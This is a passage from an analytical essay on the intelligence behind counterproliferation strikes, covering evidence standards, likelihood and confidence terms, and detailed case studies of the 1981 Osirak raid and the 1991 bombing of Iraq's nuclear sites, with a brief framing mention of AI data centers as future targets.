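# Intelligence lessons from counterproliferation strikes, from Osirak in 1981 to Iran in 2025, and what they imply for AI facilities

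## What intelligence must establish before a strike

A counterproliferation strike is a military attack meant to stop or delay another party's acquisition of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Since 1981 Israel and the United States have carried out such strikes in Iraq, Sudan, Syria and Iran. They had to know more about their targets than an air force usually does. An airfield is easy to identify, and bombing it hurts its owner whatever the owner intended. With a reactor, a chemical plant or a windowless hall, the attacker has to determine from a distance whether the site serves a weapons program, often while the owner is hiding its purpose.

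Targeting intelligence is the information a government uses to choose a target, locate it, determine what it does and predict what destroying it would achieve. Locating a known site is easier than determining its function or predicting the effect of a strike. Pilots can hit the coordinates they were given and still destroy a building that had no part in any weapon. In several of these cases, outsiders can check what the attacker believed against later evidence from inspectors, captured records or the ruins. The cases can therefore help anyone who must judge similar claims about other targets, including the data centers that train advanced AI models.

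### Six questions

A decision-maker who receives a proposal to strike meets six questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does a weapons program exist?
2. What is this building?
3. What is it for?
4. How much time is left before the program yields a weapon?
5. What other sites exist?
6. What would survive a strike?

Each of these questions needs its own evidence. A good answer to one near the top of the list should not raise confidence in the answers below it.

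Anyone who hears that a weapons program exists, or has stopped, should first ask which activities the speaker is counting. In 2007 the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment, which opened with the finding that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. A footnote limited "program" to weapon design and covert uranium work, and excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. In *CIA Support to Policymakers*, Treverton (2013) recounts how the footnote was overlooked in the uproar that followed, although the US government was campaigning against the declared enrichment. Iran could have halted its "program" as the footnote defined it and still have been moving closer to a bomb.

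Evidence that a state has a weapons program doesn't show that any particular building is part of it, since the same state also has pesticide plants and bus depots. Analysts can also identify a building correctly and still misread its purpose, because much of the relevant technology is dual-use, with both civilian and weapons applications. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes a method for listing the technically plausible steps by which a state could acquire material for a weapon, and the method deliberately leaves out whether the state intends to take them. That suits an agency deciding where to send inspectors, but a government deciding whether to bomb must also judge intent, and sometimes the other state's rulers haven't yet decided whether to build a weapon.

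A plant that is certainly part of a weapons program may still be years from producing anything, and readers of an estimate need to distinguish the earliest possible date from the probable one. The 2007 estimate gave late 2009 as the earliest Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon, but called that very unlikely. It gave 2010 to 2015 as the probable period, while the State Department's intelligence bureau judged success unlikely before 2013. An advocate of an early strike could therefore cite 2009 and an opponent could cite 2013 without either misquoting the estimate.

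Any such date also assumes that analysts know all the sites. The IAEA distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration (the listed material is as described) from its completeness (nothing is missing from the list). Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the listed sites, but testing completeness requires them to consider the whole country, and finding undeclared sites doesn't prove that none remain. If a second plant is running somewhere, destroying the first may delay the program very little.

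Finally, intelligence must establish what would survive a strike, which even a full target list doesn't show. Military analysts divide damage assessment, the estimate of what a strike physically destroyed and how that affected the enemy, into three levels. They assess the physical damage, whether the facility can still do its job, and whether the larger enterprise can still deliver. An attack can succeed on the first two levels and fail on the third, because the owner may have trucked the uranium away the week before, engineers may be at home during the strike, and copies of the designs may be stored elsewhere. Decision-makers want to know the setback, the time a strike adds before the target state can reach the capability it was seeking. That depends partly on whether the state rebuilds, how fast and how secretly, so estimating the setback requires predicting what people will decide to do.

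### What each kind of evidence can show

Satellite images show a site's location, layout and pace of construction. Repeated passes reveal changes such as a new road, a trench for cooling pipes or a power line. Analysts use these as indicators, which are visible signs from which they infer an activity they cannot see. But an ordinary photograph cannot show what is under a roof, and an owner who knows when satellites pass overhead can move or cover whatever matters. When the work needs little space, seeing no sign of it in images is also weak evidence that it isn't happening.

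Human sources and intercepted communications can reveal orders, plans and reasons, which cameras can't. An engineer who works in a building can explain its purpose, but he may know only his own part of the work, or his account may be biased because he wants money, asylum or a war. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for all US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe what affects a source's credibility, such as access, motivation, possible bias, the age of the information and the chance of deception. Intercepts are useful because the speakers usually don't know anyone else is listening, but they may still boast, lie to a superior or pass on rumor. Officials can also be sincerely wrong about their own program.

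A laboratory can identify a particular compound or mix of isotopes in a physical sample, such as dust from a wall or a scoop of soil. A sound result is strong evidence that the substance was at that spot, but it does not show how the substance got there, when, in what quantity or for what purpose. The result is also only as reliable as the record of who took and handled the sample. Purchasing records can expose an effort before any building exists, by showing what a buyer ordered and to what specification. Their weakness is again dual use, since thousands of legitimate customers buy the same pumps and solvents. An order also does not show that the buyer has a working machine.

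IAEA inspectors work inside the building, where they count items, take measurements and samples, fix seals and review surveillance recordings. Over years they build continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and how much there is. But they depend on the access the state gives them. The agency's list of concealment methods includes falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies, material borrowed from another facility during an inspection, and obstruction.

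Treverton's account of the discovery of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz shows how these kinds of evidence depend on one another. In August 2002 a dissident group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly named the site. The undisclosed building was not in itself a breach of Iran's agreement with the IAEA, which at the time required Iran to disclose a new facility only six months before nuclear material went in. In March 2003 a research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, studied commercial satellite images and concluded that the site had two large underground halls for enrichment. That June the IAEA reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and the places where it had processed that material. Together, these sources revealed the site's location and scale and the undeclared material, but they left the purpose of the work open. In November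 2003 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that the undeclared work was related to a weapons program, but in 2007 US agencies judged with high confidence that Iranian military entities had been working on a weapon until the fall of 2003.

Analysts usually need an assumption to get from evidence to a conclusion, and ODNI requires them to distinguish the three. Suppose a photograph shows a new high-voltage line running to a remote hall. The line is information, "only an enrichment plant would need so much power here" is an assumption, and "the hall is an enrichment plant" is a judgment. A sharper photograph of the line would not strengthen the judgment, because the weak point is the assumption. ODNI also asks analysts to explain how the judgment would change if the assumption were wrong, and any reader of an assessment can fairly ask for the same explanation.

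### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies rate their judgments in two ways. Likelihood is how probable they think something is, and confidence (high, medium or low) is how well the evidence supports the judgment.

Suppose analysts say that a building probably houses a reactor, meaning a 70 percent chance. They could base that estimate on years of images and several independent sources, which on balance point to a reactor but leave real doubt, or on one photograph and a feeling about the roofline. A single new report would hardly change the estimate in the first case, but could move it to 20 or 95 percent in the second. This difference matters a great deal because a strike cannot be undone. If confidence is low and there is time, the obvious course is to collect more intelligence.

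For likelihood, ODNI prescribes these terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely (or probable) | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence has no such scale. In the 2007 estimate, "high" confidence meant that the information was of high quality or that the nature of the question permitted a solid answer, though the estimate warned that such judgments could still be wrong. "Moderate" (the equivalent of medium) meant that the information was credible and plausible but not sufficiently corroborated, and "low" meant that it was fragmentary or questionable, or that there were serious concerns about the sources. National Intelligence University (2024), using information up to April 2019, found that most agencies used the same three levels but disagreed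 on the criteria. All put the quality of sources first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. The paper also mentions an apparent default to "moderate" for most products. If that is right, readers learn rather little from the word.

The 2007 estimate assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear policy, raised a deeper objection, asking how evidence that inspires so little confidence could make anything probable rather than merely plausible. The National Intelligence University paper partly agrees. It treats "almost certainly" paired with low confidence as nonsense, and calls the two ratings separate but not separable. ODNI now forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but that rule doesn't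 answer the objection. A low-confidence "probably" can make sense if the likelihood rests on something other than the weak reports, such as how states in a similar position have usually behaved, but the analyst then needs to tell the reader what that basis is.

The likelihood of being right also shrinks when a plan depends on several judgments at once. If each of the six answers has an 80 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are right is about 26 percent (0.8 to the sixth power). In ODNI's table, 80 percent is the top of the "likely" band and 26 percent is "unlikely". At 95 percent each, the chance that all six are right is about 74 percent. Some strikes don't need all six (wrecking a reactor may be worthwhile even if a second site exists), so this calculation is only an illustration. But a single confidence level for "the intelligence" hides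 this problem. Treverton reports that Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser when the 2007 estimate appeared, later proposed addressing it with a pie chart of everything the government would like to know, with each slice sized by its importance and marked to show how much the agencies knew.

### Nuclear and chemical basics

A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and how fast a state accumulates this material largely determines how fast its weapons program can advance.

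A state that wants plutonium for a weapon needs a reactor to make it. Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238, and in a running reactor some of those atoms absorb a neutron and become plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically, so a state that has a reactor but no means of reprocessing cannot use its plutonium in a weapon.

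The uranium route needs no reactor. It relies on the other main isotope, uranium-235, which makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, typically in centrifuges that spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outward. Each centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so a plant links many in series. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent and weapons-grade at about 90 percent. Most of the work of reaching 90 percent is done by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent, because natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, and at 20 percent only four of those remain.

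The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the manufacture of a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. At 90 percent enrichment, that is about 28 kilograms of uranium, or less than two litres of metal. Some experts think these thresholds are too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a skilled builder needs only 3 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a 20-kiloton weapon, and an unskilled builder needs 6 or 16. The IAEA's figures allow for losses in processing, which may explain part of the gap.

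The IAEA also estimates how long it takes to turn material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It estimates 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks from pure oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. These figures assume that every necessary plant exists, that the state has tested its processes, and that the other components of the weapon are ready. They also exclude transport and final assembly, so they are minimum times rather than forecasts of when a state will have a bomb.

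A chemical weapons precursor is a chemical used at some stage in making a toxic agent. Many precursors have ordinary commercial uses in dyes, plastics or pesticides, but some have almost none, so how much analysts can infer about a factory from a precursor depends on which one it is.

### The cases by date

- **7 June 1981, Iraq:** Israeli aircraft bomb the Osirak reactor near Baghdad.
- **January–February 1991, Iraq:** a US-led coalition bombs suspected nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites during the Gulf War.
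- **20 August 1998, Sudan:** US cruise missiles destroy the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum.
- **October 2002–March 2003, Iraq:** US agencies issue an estimate on Iraqi weapons programs, and a US-led coalition invades.
- **6 September 2007, Syria:** Israeli aircraft destroy a building at al-Kibar, in the east of the country.
- **From June 2025, Iran:** Israel, and then the United States, attack Iran's nuclear sites.

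## Judging purpose and time left: Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981

Israel knew where the Osirak reactor was. France had sold it openly, the IAEA inspected the site, and its white concrete dome stood at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, about 25 kilometres from Baghdad. Israel and its critics disagreed about what Iraq wanted the reactor for and how soon it could help Iraq build a bomb. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012), the CIA gave Israel almost unlimited access to satellite images of Tuwaitha. But photographs couldn't settle either question.

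### The reactor and its fuel

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), that type would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a copy of Osiris, a French research reactor for testing how materials behave under radiation. The French combined "Osiris" and "Iraq" to name it Osirak, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz 1.

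The United Nations expert study *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations and Its Grave Consequences* (1983) describes the reactor's design and reprints an IAEA briefing paper on it from December 1981. The fuel assemblies sat in a grid at the bottom of an open-topped tank of water about 10 metres deep, so an inspector could look down and count them. Many accounts give the reactor's power as 70 megawatts, which is the figure for Osiris. The IAEA put it at 40 megawatts and explained that Iraq's climate ruled out a higher power without substantial changes.

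The fuel was weapons-grade, at 93 percent uranium-235, and contained too little uranium-238 to produce more than a trace of plutonium in normal running. To get plutonium, Iraq would have had to place natural or depleted uranium, which it owned, in or around the core as "targets" for the neutrons. Iraq could therefore have pursued a bomb either by diverting the fuel or by breeding plutonium in targets.

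By June 1981 France had delivered about 12 kilograms of fuel, less than half of the IAEA's significant quantity. Six months after the strike, Gruemm, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, concluded in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that diverting this fuel "could not have led to a nuclear explosive". His conclusion is only as sound as the IAEA's threshold. By the Natural Resources Defense Council's lower estimates, 12 kilograms would have been more than enough for a skilled builder but too little for an unskilled one. The IAEA planned to inspect every two weeks once the fresh fuel on site exceeded a significant quantity.

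Iraq had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections under it. French personnel were to manage the reactor through 1989, and France had pledged to withhold fuel if Iraq misused it, as Bennett Ramberg recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*.

### Israel's case and Wilson's visit

*Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) sets out the Israeli reasoning, based partly on interviews with Israeli policymakers. Iraq had plenty of oil and had barely used its Soviet-supplied research reactor. It had sought a reactor good at making plutonium and insisted on weapons-grade fuel, while Israel was urging France to supply a less enriched fuel called Caramel. Iraq also considered itself at war with Israel. In September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, called the French deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic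 weapon", whatever its declared purpose.

Most of these points have an innocent explanation too. According to the United Nations study, Iraqi researchers needed a stronger neutron source than the Soviet reactor offered, and wanted to test fuel for a planned power station. Caramel fuel was not yet commercially available. A politician courting Arab opinion might also boast about a bomb he had no means of building. Still, Iraq's choices and Saddam's boast together made a fair case that he wanted at least the option of a weapon, though they were much weaker evidence of whether this reactor would give him one.

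Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist, inspected the damaged reactor in December 1982. The Christian Science Monitor's *Physicist calls Iraqi effort to make A-arms unlikely* reports his findings from *Nature*. He saw no sign that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, thought the reactor unsuitable for making enough plutonium, and estimated that Iraq would need another nine years to develop a weapon if it wanted one. In a later statement for the Institute for Public Accuracy, he called the whole Iraqi program before 1981 peaceful.

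Wilson could see the layout of the reactor's core and work out what someone could do with it, so his visit is good evidence against the claim that Osirak was an efficient bomb factory. But inspecting the ruin could not show him what Saddam had told his aides, so the visit is poor evidence that Iraq's intentions were peaceful. Ramberg, citing research in captured Iraqi records, reports that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

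### The plutonium estimates

The published estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could make in a year differ by a factor of sixteen. The table combines figures collected by Reiter with figures from Gruemm and the IAEA briefing paper. The third column shows how long Osirak would take to reach the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold at each annual rate.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg | Stated assumptions |
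|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years | No uranium blanket around the core |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg | 4 years | Not stated |
| IAEA briefing paper, 1981 | Up to about 2 kg | At least 4 years | Targets inside the core only; 40 megawatts |
| France | About 4 kg | 2 years | Not stated |
| Israel | About 8 kg | 1 year | Not stated |
| CIA, 1983 | Up to 10 kg | 10 months | Blanket around the core |
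| Gruemm, 1981 | 8–16 kg | 6–12 months | Targets in the core and a blanket; several loads of fuel a year |

The estimates differ mostly because they assume different locations for the targets. If Iraq had put the targets only inside the core, they would have competed with the fuel for space, and the reactor would have produced a kilogram or two of plutonium a year. If Iraq had also surrounded the core with a blanket of natural uranium, the targets would have caught many more neutrons. This alone explains the tenfold difference between the CIA's two figures. Israel's figure is close to the blanket estimates, although Reiter does not report what Israel's analysts assumed. The assumed reactor power matters less. Other things being equal, assuming 70 megawatts instead of 40 would give about 75 percent more plutonium.

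The configurations that made the most plutonium were also the hardest to hide. A blanket would have been visible from the edge of the pool and might have needed extra cooling equipment. The CIA, which gave one of the highest figures, strongly believed that Iraq would have had difficulty building a blanket without the IAEA or the French detecting it. Anyone who cites such an estimate of 8 or 10 kilograms a year therefore also has to assume that the inspectors and technicians were absent or noticed nothing. Reiter found that one Israeli history of the raid quotes Gruemm's figure of one or two bombs' worth a year, although Gruemm's point was that the fuel consumption needed to make that much plutonium would have revealed what Iraq was doing.

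Critics, the best known of whom was Roger Richter, a former IAEA inspector who had not worked in Iraq, replied that Iraq could have used the slower method in secret. It would load natural uranium into the core after each inspection and remove it before the next. According to the IAEA briefing paper, operators would have to lift out about 20 intensely radioactive targets before each visit, each a metre long and weighing up to 20 kilograms, carry them away in heavy shielded flasks, and put some 35 fuel assemblies back in their normal places. One bomb would take about 500 targets and more than 1,000 movements, in view of cameras taking a picture every few minutes. The figure of 500 targets looks low, because at 20 a month they would take about two years, whereas the paper's own figure for plutonium output implies at least four. The US Congressional Research Service thought that even if Iraq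 evaded every inspection, it would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make enough plutonium for one warhead.

But the cameras had not yet been installed when Israel bombed the reactor, and the IAEA was still drafting the detailed safeguards arrangements. The agency's defence therefore rested on measures that it intended to take and expected Iraq to accept. Iraq had recently given some reason to doubt that it would. After an Iranian air raid in September 1980, it kept inspectors out for a few months. When they returned in January 1981, they had to work at night under blackout rules, though they accounted for all the fuel.

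Israel's better argument was that Iraq could openly abandon the safeguards. Gruemm quotes the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who considered the safeguards system good "as long as it is respected" but noted that a state could leave the treaty at three months' notice. Gruemm conceded that detection deters only if punishment follows, and asked whether the Security Council would impose it.

Even then Iraq would have needed fuel. In the IAEA's core-only scenario, the reactor used three or four full loads a year to make at most 2 kilograms of plutonium, so each load would have yielded less than 700 grams. A blanket would have improved the yield, but Gruemm's estimate for a blanket also assumes several loads a year. Iraq would therefore have had to stockpile fuel before breaking with France. Three loads of the size already delivered would have contained more than 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enough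 to make a bomb directly from the fuel, without plutonium. A stockpile of fresh French fuel was therefore a more serious danger than the plutonium that dominated the public argument, and France could control that danger by limiting deliveries.

### The secret chamber

After the raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin also claimed that the reactor had secret underground facilities. Gruemm describes an allegation that a laboratory for making plutonium was hidden from inspectors 40 metres below the reactor. The alleged depth later became 4 metres. An August 1981 press report, *Bombed reactor is an Iraqi "national shame"*, noted that Begin had given different depths, and it flatly denied that the facilities existed. The report also wrongly describes Osirak as a power station, so its denial carries little weight on its own.

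Gruemm's explanation is much better because it identifies the room as the vault, four metres down, for the machinery that moved the control rods. A thick concrete slab lined with steel shielded the vault from the reactor so that maintenance workers could enter, and this shielding kept out the neutrons needed to produce plutonium. Someone on the Israeli side had apparently seen the vault on a plan or in a description and mistaken its depth and function.

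There was another underground room, a large hall into which the reactor would send a beam of neutrons for experiments. Reiter lists it as a possible but less efficient place to make plutonium. Gruemm agrees that some could have been made there, but much more slowly than with targets in and around the core, and says that inspectors would have assessed the hall before start-up. Begin's claim about the vault was wrong even with the depth corrected.

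### How much time was left

In the fall of 1980 Israeli military intelligence reported that the reactor would begin operating between July and November 1981. Begin treated this as the deadline for a strike, because he believed that bombing a running reactor would spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad, which Wilson later disputed. The danger to Israel's survival depended on when Iraq would have a bomb, and the start-up date did not establish that. After start-up Iraq would still have had to make the plutonium, separate it and design a weapon. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), a study of preemptive counterproliferation, reports that some estimates in 1981 put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away and others only one or two.

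On 14 October 1980 Begin raised the question of a strike with his security cabinet. General Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, was among those who doubted that Iraq could build a weapon and that a strike would succeed, and who expected serious political damage in and beyond the Arab world. Saguy and Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, later pressed Begin to call off the attack while the immediate danger seemed to have paused. Both men had access to the secret intelligence, but they disagreed with Begin about how likely the worst case was and how much risk Israel should run to prevent it. Begin told the cabinet that there would be no second Holocaust. He found even a modest chance of an Iraqi bomb intolerable, so a longer estimate of the time left would probably not have changed his mind.

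Despite his doubts, Saguy seems to have considered the reactor dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in September 1980 Israel's chief of army intelligence, apparently Saguy, urged Iran to bomb it. Two Iranian Phantom jets attacked it on 30 September, during a larger raid on a power station. A CIA situation report quoted in Fields's *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025) concluded that they had hit "only secondary buildings" at the nuclear site.

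The Iranian raid caused little damage, but it disrupted the inspections and prompted what looked like a confession. An Iraqi official assured the Iranians that the reactor threatened only "the Zionist enemy". Ford, citing a newspaper quotation, attributes the remark to Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz, while Air & Space Forces Magazine attributes a similar message to Saddam. The remark fits a weapons program, but Iraq was at war with Iran and wanted no more raids on Tuwaitha, so it had reason to say this even if it wasn't true.

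Begin also faced an election. He was behind in the polls and doubted that his rival, Shimon Peres, would attack the reactor if elected. On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s dropped sixteen bombs on it in 80 seconds, and fourteen hit. The planners had chosen a Sunday because they thought the foreign technicians would have the day off, but the technicians took Fridays off. Most had gone home by the time of the attack, but one French technician died.

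### What Iraqi sources added

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, rewrote the history of the Iraqi program from new Iraqi sources, including interviews with Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who later ran it. She found that before the strike Iraq's pursuit of a weapon was "both directionless and disorganized". It lacked steady political direction and larger facilities outside the reach of inspectors. That changed in September 1981, when Iraq set up a secret program with its own staff, ample money and a clear mandate from Saddam, according to a passage of hers quoted in Media Matters' *WSJ Distorts Osirak Strike Outcome To Justify Pre-Emptive Strike* (2011).

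Other evidence fits this account. In 1979 and 1980 Saddam arrested two of his senior nuclear scientists, Hussain al-Shahristani and then Jafar, who had complained about al-Shahristani's arrest. If Saddam had been in a hurry for a bomb, he would presumably have kept them at work. After the strike he brought Jafar back and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. According to Reiter, the program grew after the attack from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

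The Iraqi testimony also needs some caution, because scientists who worked on a forbidden weapon may prefer a history in which Israel provoked them into it. Physics Today reported as early as 1992 that Iraqis had attributed the secret enrichment program to the Osirak bombing. Jafar was in detention during much of the period before the strike, so he can't have observed all of the drift. The contrary evidence has problems too. Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979. But Saddam's son-in-law called Hamza a "professional liar", and a former inspector who had worked with Hamza concluded that he exaggerated.

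Most of this evidence is consistent. Saddam wanted a bomb, and his scientists had calculated how much plutonium Osirak could make, but he had not yet built an organization capable of producing a weapon. Israel was right about his ambition but wrong to infer from it and the reactor that Iraq had a program close to success.

### Whether the strike slowed Iraq or spurred it

The strongest reply to Braut-Hegghammer is that although Saddam redoubled his efforts after the strike, he already wanted a bomb and might have started a secret program anyway once inspectors had frustrated him at Osirak. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the strike Reiter considers the best, argues that it forced Iraq to abandon plutonium and turn to uranium enrichment, which was so difficult that Iraq still had no weapon in 1991. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route,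 but finds that it also triggered the secret program. Ford credits the strike with at least five to ten years of reprieve.

Reiter rejects the claim of a substantial delay. Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above Gruemm's highest figure. If the reactor could have made only a kilogram or two undetected, and France would have cut off the fuel on discovering anything larger, then Osirak would have brought Iraq little closer to a bomb even without the strike. By 1991 Iraq also hadn't solved other problems, such as designing the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core. It would have faced those problems with either plutonium or uranium, so the absence of an Iraqi bomb in 1991 does not show that the strike caused a delay. Betts, in *The Osirak fallacy*, also finds no evidence of delay and thinks the attack may have accelerated the program.

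Reiter is persuasive about the reactor, but less persuasive when he argues that the attack started a secret program "probably sooner" than Iraq would have done otherwise. That is plausible, given what happened in September 1981, but it requires a guess about when Saddam would have lost patience with Osirak. The net setback was the time Iraq lost by taking the harder route minus the time it gained through greater effort, and nobody has measured either. The evidence is too weak to support confident claims that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb by a decade, or that it created an Iraqi bomb program out of nothing.

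Before the strike, Israeli intelligence knew the building well. It had identified the reactor type and the fuel, and it knew that the reactor had not yet started. Its estimate of the start-up date was credible because construction was in its final stage, but the strike prevented anyone from checking it. Israeli intelligence overestimated how directly the reactor led to a weapon. It could only predict how Saddam would respond, and a more detailed plan of the Tuwaitha site would hardly have improved that prediction.

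The strike also left intact the material on the site that was most useful for a bomb. In November 1981 IAEA inspectors found all 39 French fuel assemblies, containing about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Thirty-eight were in the pool of the small reactor next door, which the bombs had missed, and one was in a rack in the reactor hall. Shortly before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq tried and failed to turn its stock of safeguarded fuel into a bomb.

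## Estimating the sites missing from a target list: Iraq, 1991

When a US-led coalition began bombing Iraq in January 1991, its target list had two nuclear sites: the Tuwaitha research centre, where the ruins of Osirak stood, and Al Qaim, about 300 kilometres northwest of Baghdad, where Iraq mined and processed uranium ore. By the end of October 1991, United Nations inspectors had uncovered 21 facilities that had been part of Iraq's nuclear program.

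Both counts come from the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study by civilian and military analysts, but they don't measure quite the same thing. For example, the planners treated Tuwaitha as one target, while Iraq later declared 23 buildings there. *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the U.S. Congress, found that American agencies also sorted sites into categories inconsistently. A list can also grow without anyone learning much. According to the Air Force survey, the files on Iraq's Scud missiles grew from 24 entries to 121 in the five months before the war, mostly because the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began numbering each launch site separately. But differences in counting can't fully explain the gap in the nuclear list, which lacked both of Iraq's large enrichment plants and its main weapons laboratory.

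### A program designed to survive bombing

In the secret program that followed the 1981 strike, Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. The U.S. Air Force survey concludes that the switch was meant to make the program harder to bomb. Osirak had been one conspicuous building, but Iraq could enrich uranium in several ordinary-looking ones. It worked on three methods in parallel: gas centrifuges, chemical enrichment and electromagnetic isotope separation. Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that they had also studied putting reactors and other nuclear plants underground, solely to protect them from air attack, but had rejected the idea as too expensive.

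In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay wrote that the program employed an estimated 20,000 workers besides its scientists, and they thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. Electromagnetic separation was the most advanced of the three methods. Iraq built two industrial plants for it, at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat, each meant to produce 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. Together they would have produced roughly one IAEA "significant quantity" a year.

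Before the war, however, Iraq had produced very little enriched uranium. Tarmiya had room for 90 separators. Iraq started eight in September 1990, and they made about half a kilogram of uranium enriched to 4 percent. Ash Sharqat was 85 percent complete when coalition aircraft destroyed it. According to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the inspectors' reports by the Federation of American Scientists, the IAEA found no indication that Iraq had ever produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material. An estimate of 18 to 30 months presumably assumes that Iraq would have finished both plants and run them roughly as designed.

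### Why outside agencies missed it

Electromagnetic separation uses a machine called a calutron, which gives uranium atoms an electric charge and fires them through a magnetic field that bends their path into a half-circle. The heavier uranium-238 follows a slightly wider path than uranium-235, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The radius grows with the square root of the mass, so the two radii differ by only about 0.6 percent. At a radius of 1.2 metres, as in Tarmiya's larger machines, the isotopes land about 15 millimetres apart. A beam carries few atoms at a time, so a plant needs many machines, enormous magnets and a great deal of electricity.

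The United States used calutrons to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later turned to cheaper methods. In 1991 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described calutrons as old, expensive and energy-intensive. The evidence that reached Western agencies before the war pointed to centrifuges instead. According to the U.S. Air Force survey, the West believed that Iraq's program had been mostly dormant until the late 1980s, when signs of centrifuge plants emerged. Iraq was working on centrifuges, but the evidence of that work did not expose its most advanced enrichment effort, which used calutrons.

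Calutrons were expensive, but that mattered less to Iraq, which had money and needed a method it could pursue without attracting notice. exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* calls Iraq's buying strategy for the calutrons "highly successful" in advancing the work while keeping it secret. The parts included soft-iron pieces and power supplies, and Iraq reverse-engineered the power supplies. The CIA's *Iraq* (2002) described the technique as "antiquated" but also as Iraq's most successful way of enriching uranium.

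Gsponer (2001), an outsider, writes in *Iraq's calutrons* that he had concluded by 1979 that Iraq meant to use calutrons. If he is right, Iraq's interest in them began before the Israeli strike in 1981. But he wrote his report on this only in 1995, after inspectors had made the calutrons public, so his account is weak evidence of what anyone could have known at the time.

American intelligence had also spent decades watching the Soviet Union. The planning volume of the U.S. Air Force survey describes the files on Iraq in August 1990 as inadequate and outdated, and the satellites as poorly placed and equipped to watch the region. Iraq had already shown that it could hide a large weapons effort. In early 1988 it fired scores of missiles at Iranian cities from farther away than its Soviet-made Scuds could reach. Western agencies had apparently known nothing of the project to extend the Scuds'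 range until the missiles landed.

IAEA inspectors visited Iraq during these years, but they were checking the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha itself. Iraq had calutron equipment there and ran three campaigns in the site's shielded laboratory to separate plutonium from irradiated material, recovering about five grams. The inspectors' records of the declared fuel could therefore be correct even though the list of Iraq's nuclear activities was badly incomplete.

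### Tarmiya

Tarmiya, a huge complex 30 kilometres northwest of Baghdad, had an entry in the American national target files before the war, but nobody had understood what it was for. The nuclear list of 16 January therefore omitted it, and planners later added it as a "suspected" nuclear facility.

An enrichment plant of this kind would normally be recognisable by its power supply, but this site had no visible electrical capacity and no security fence, according to FAS. Inspectors discovered only later that an underground 30-kilovolt line fed it from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometres away. Sharper photographs would not have helped, because there was no fence or power line to see. To identify the plant from overhead images, an analyst would have had to suspect the site already and ask what the distant substation was for.

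American planners and analysts misread other sites in a similar way. The table compares what several sites did with how the planners classified them. It draws on the U.S. Air Force survey and, for Furat, on a Pentagon briefing reported by the Los Angeles Times (1991).

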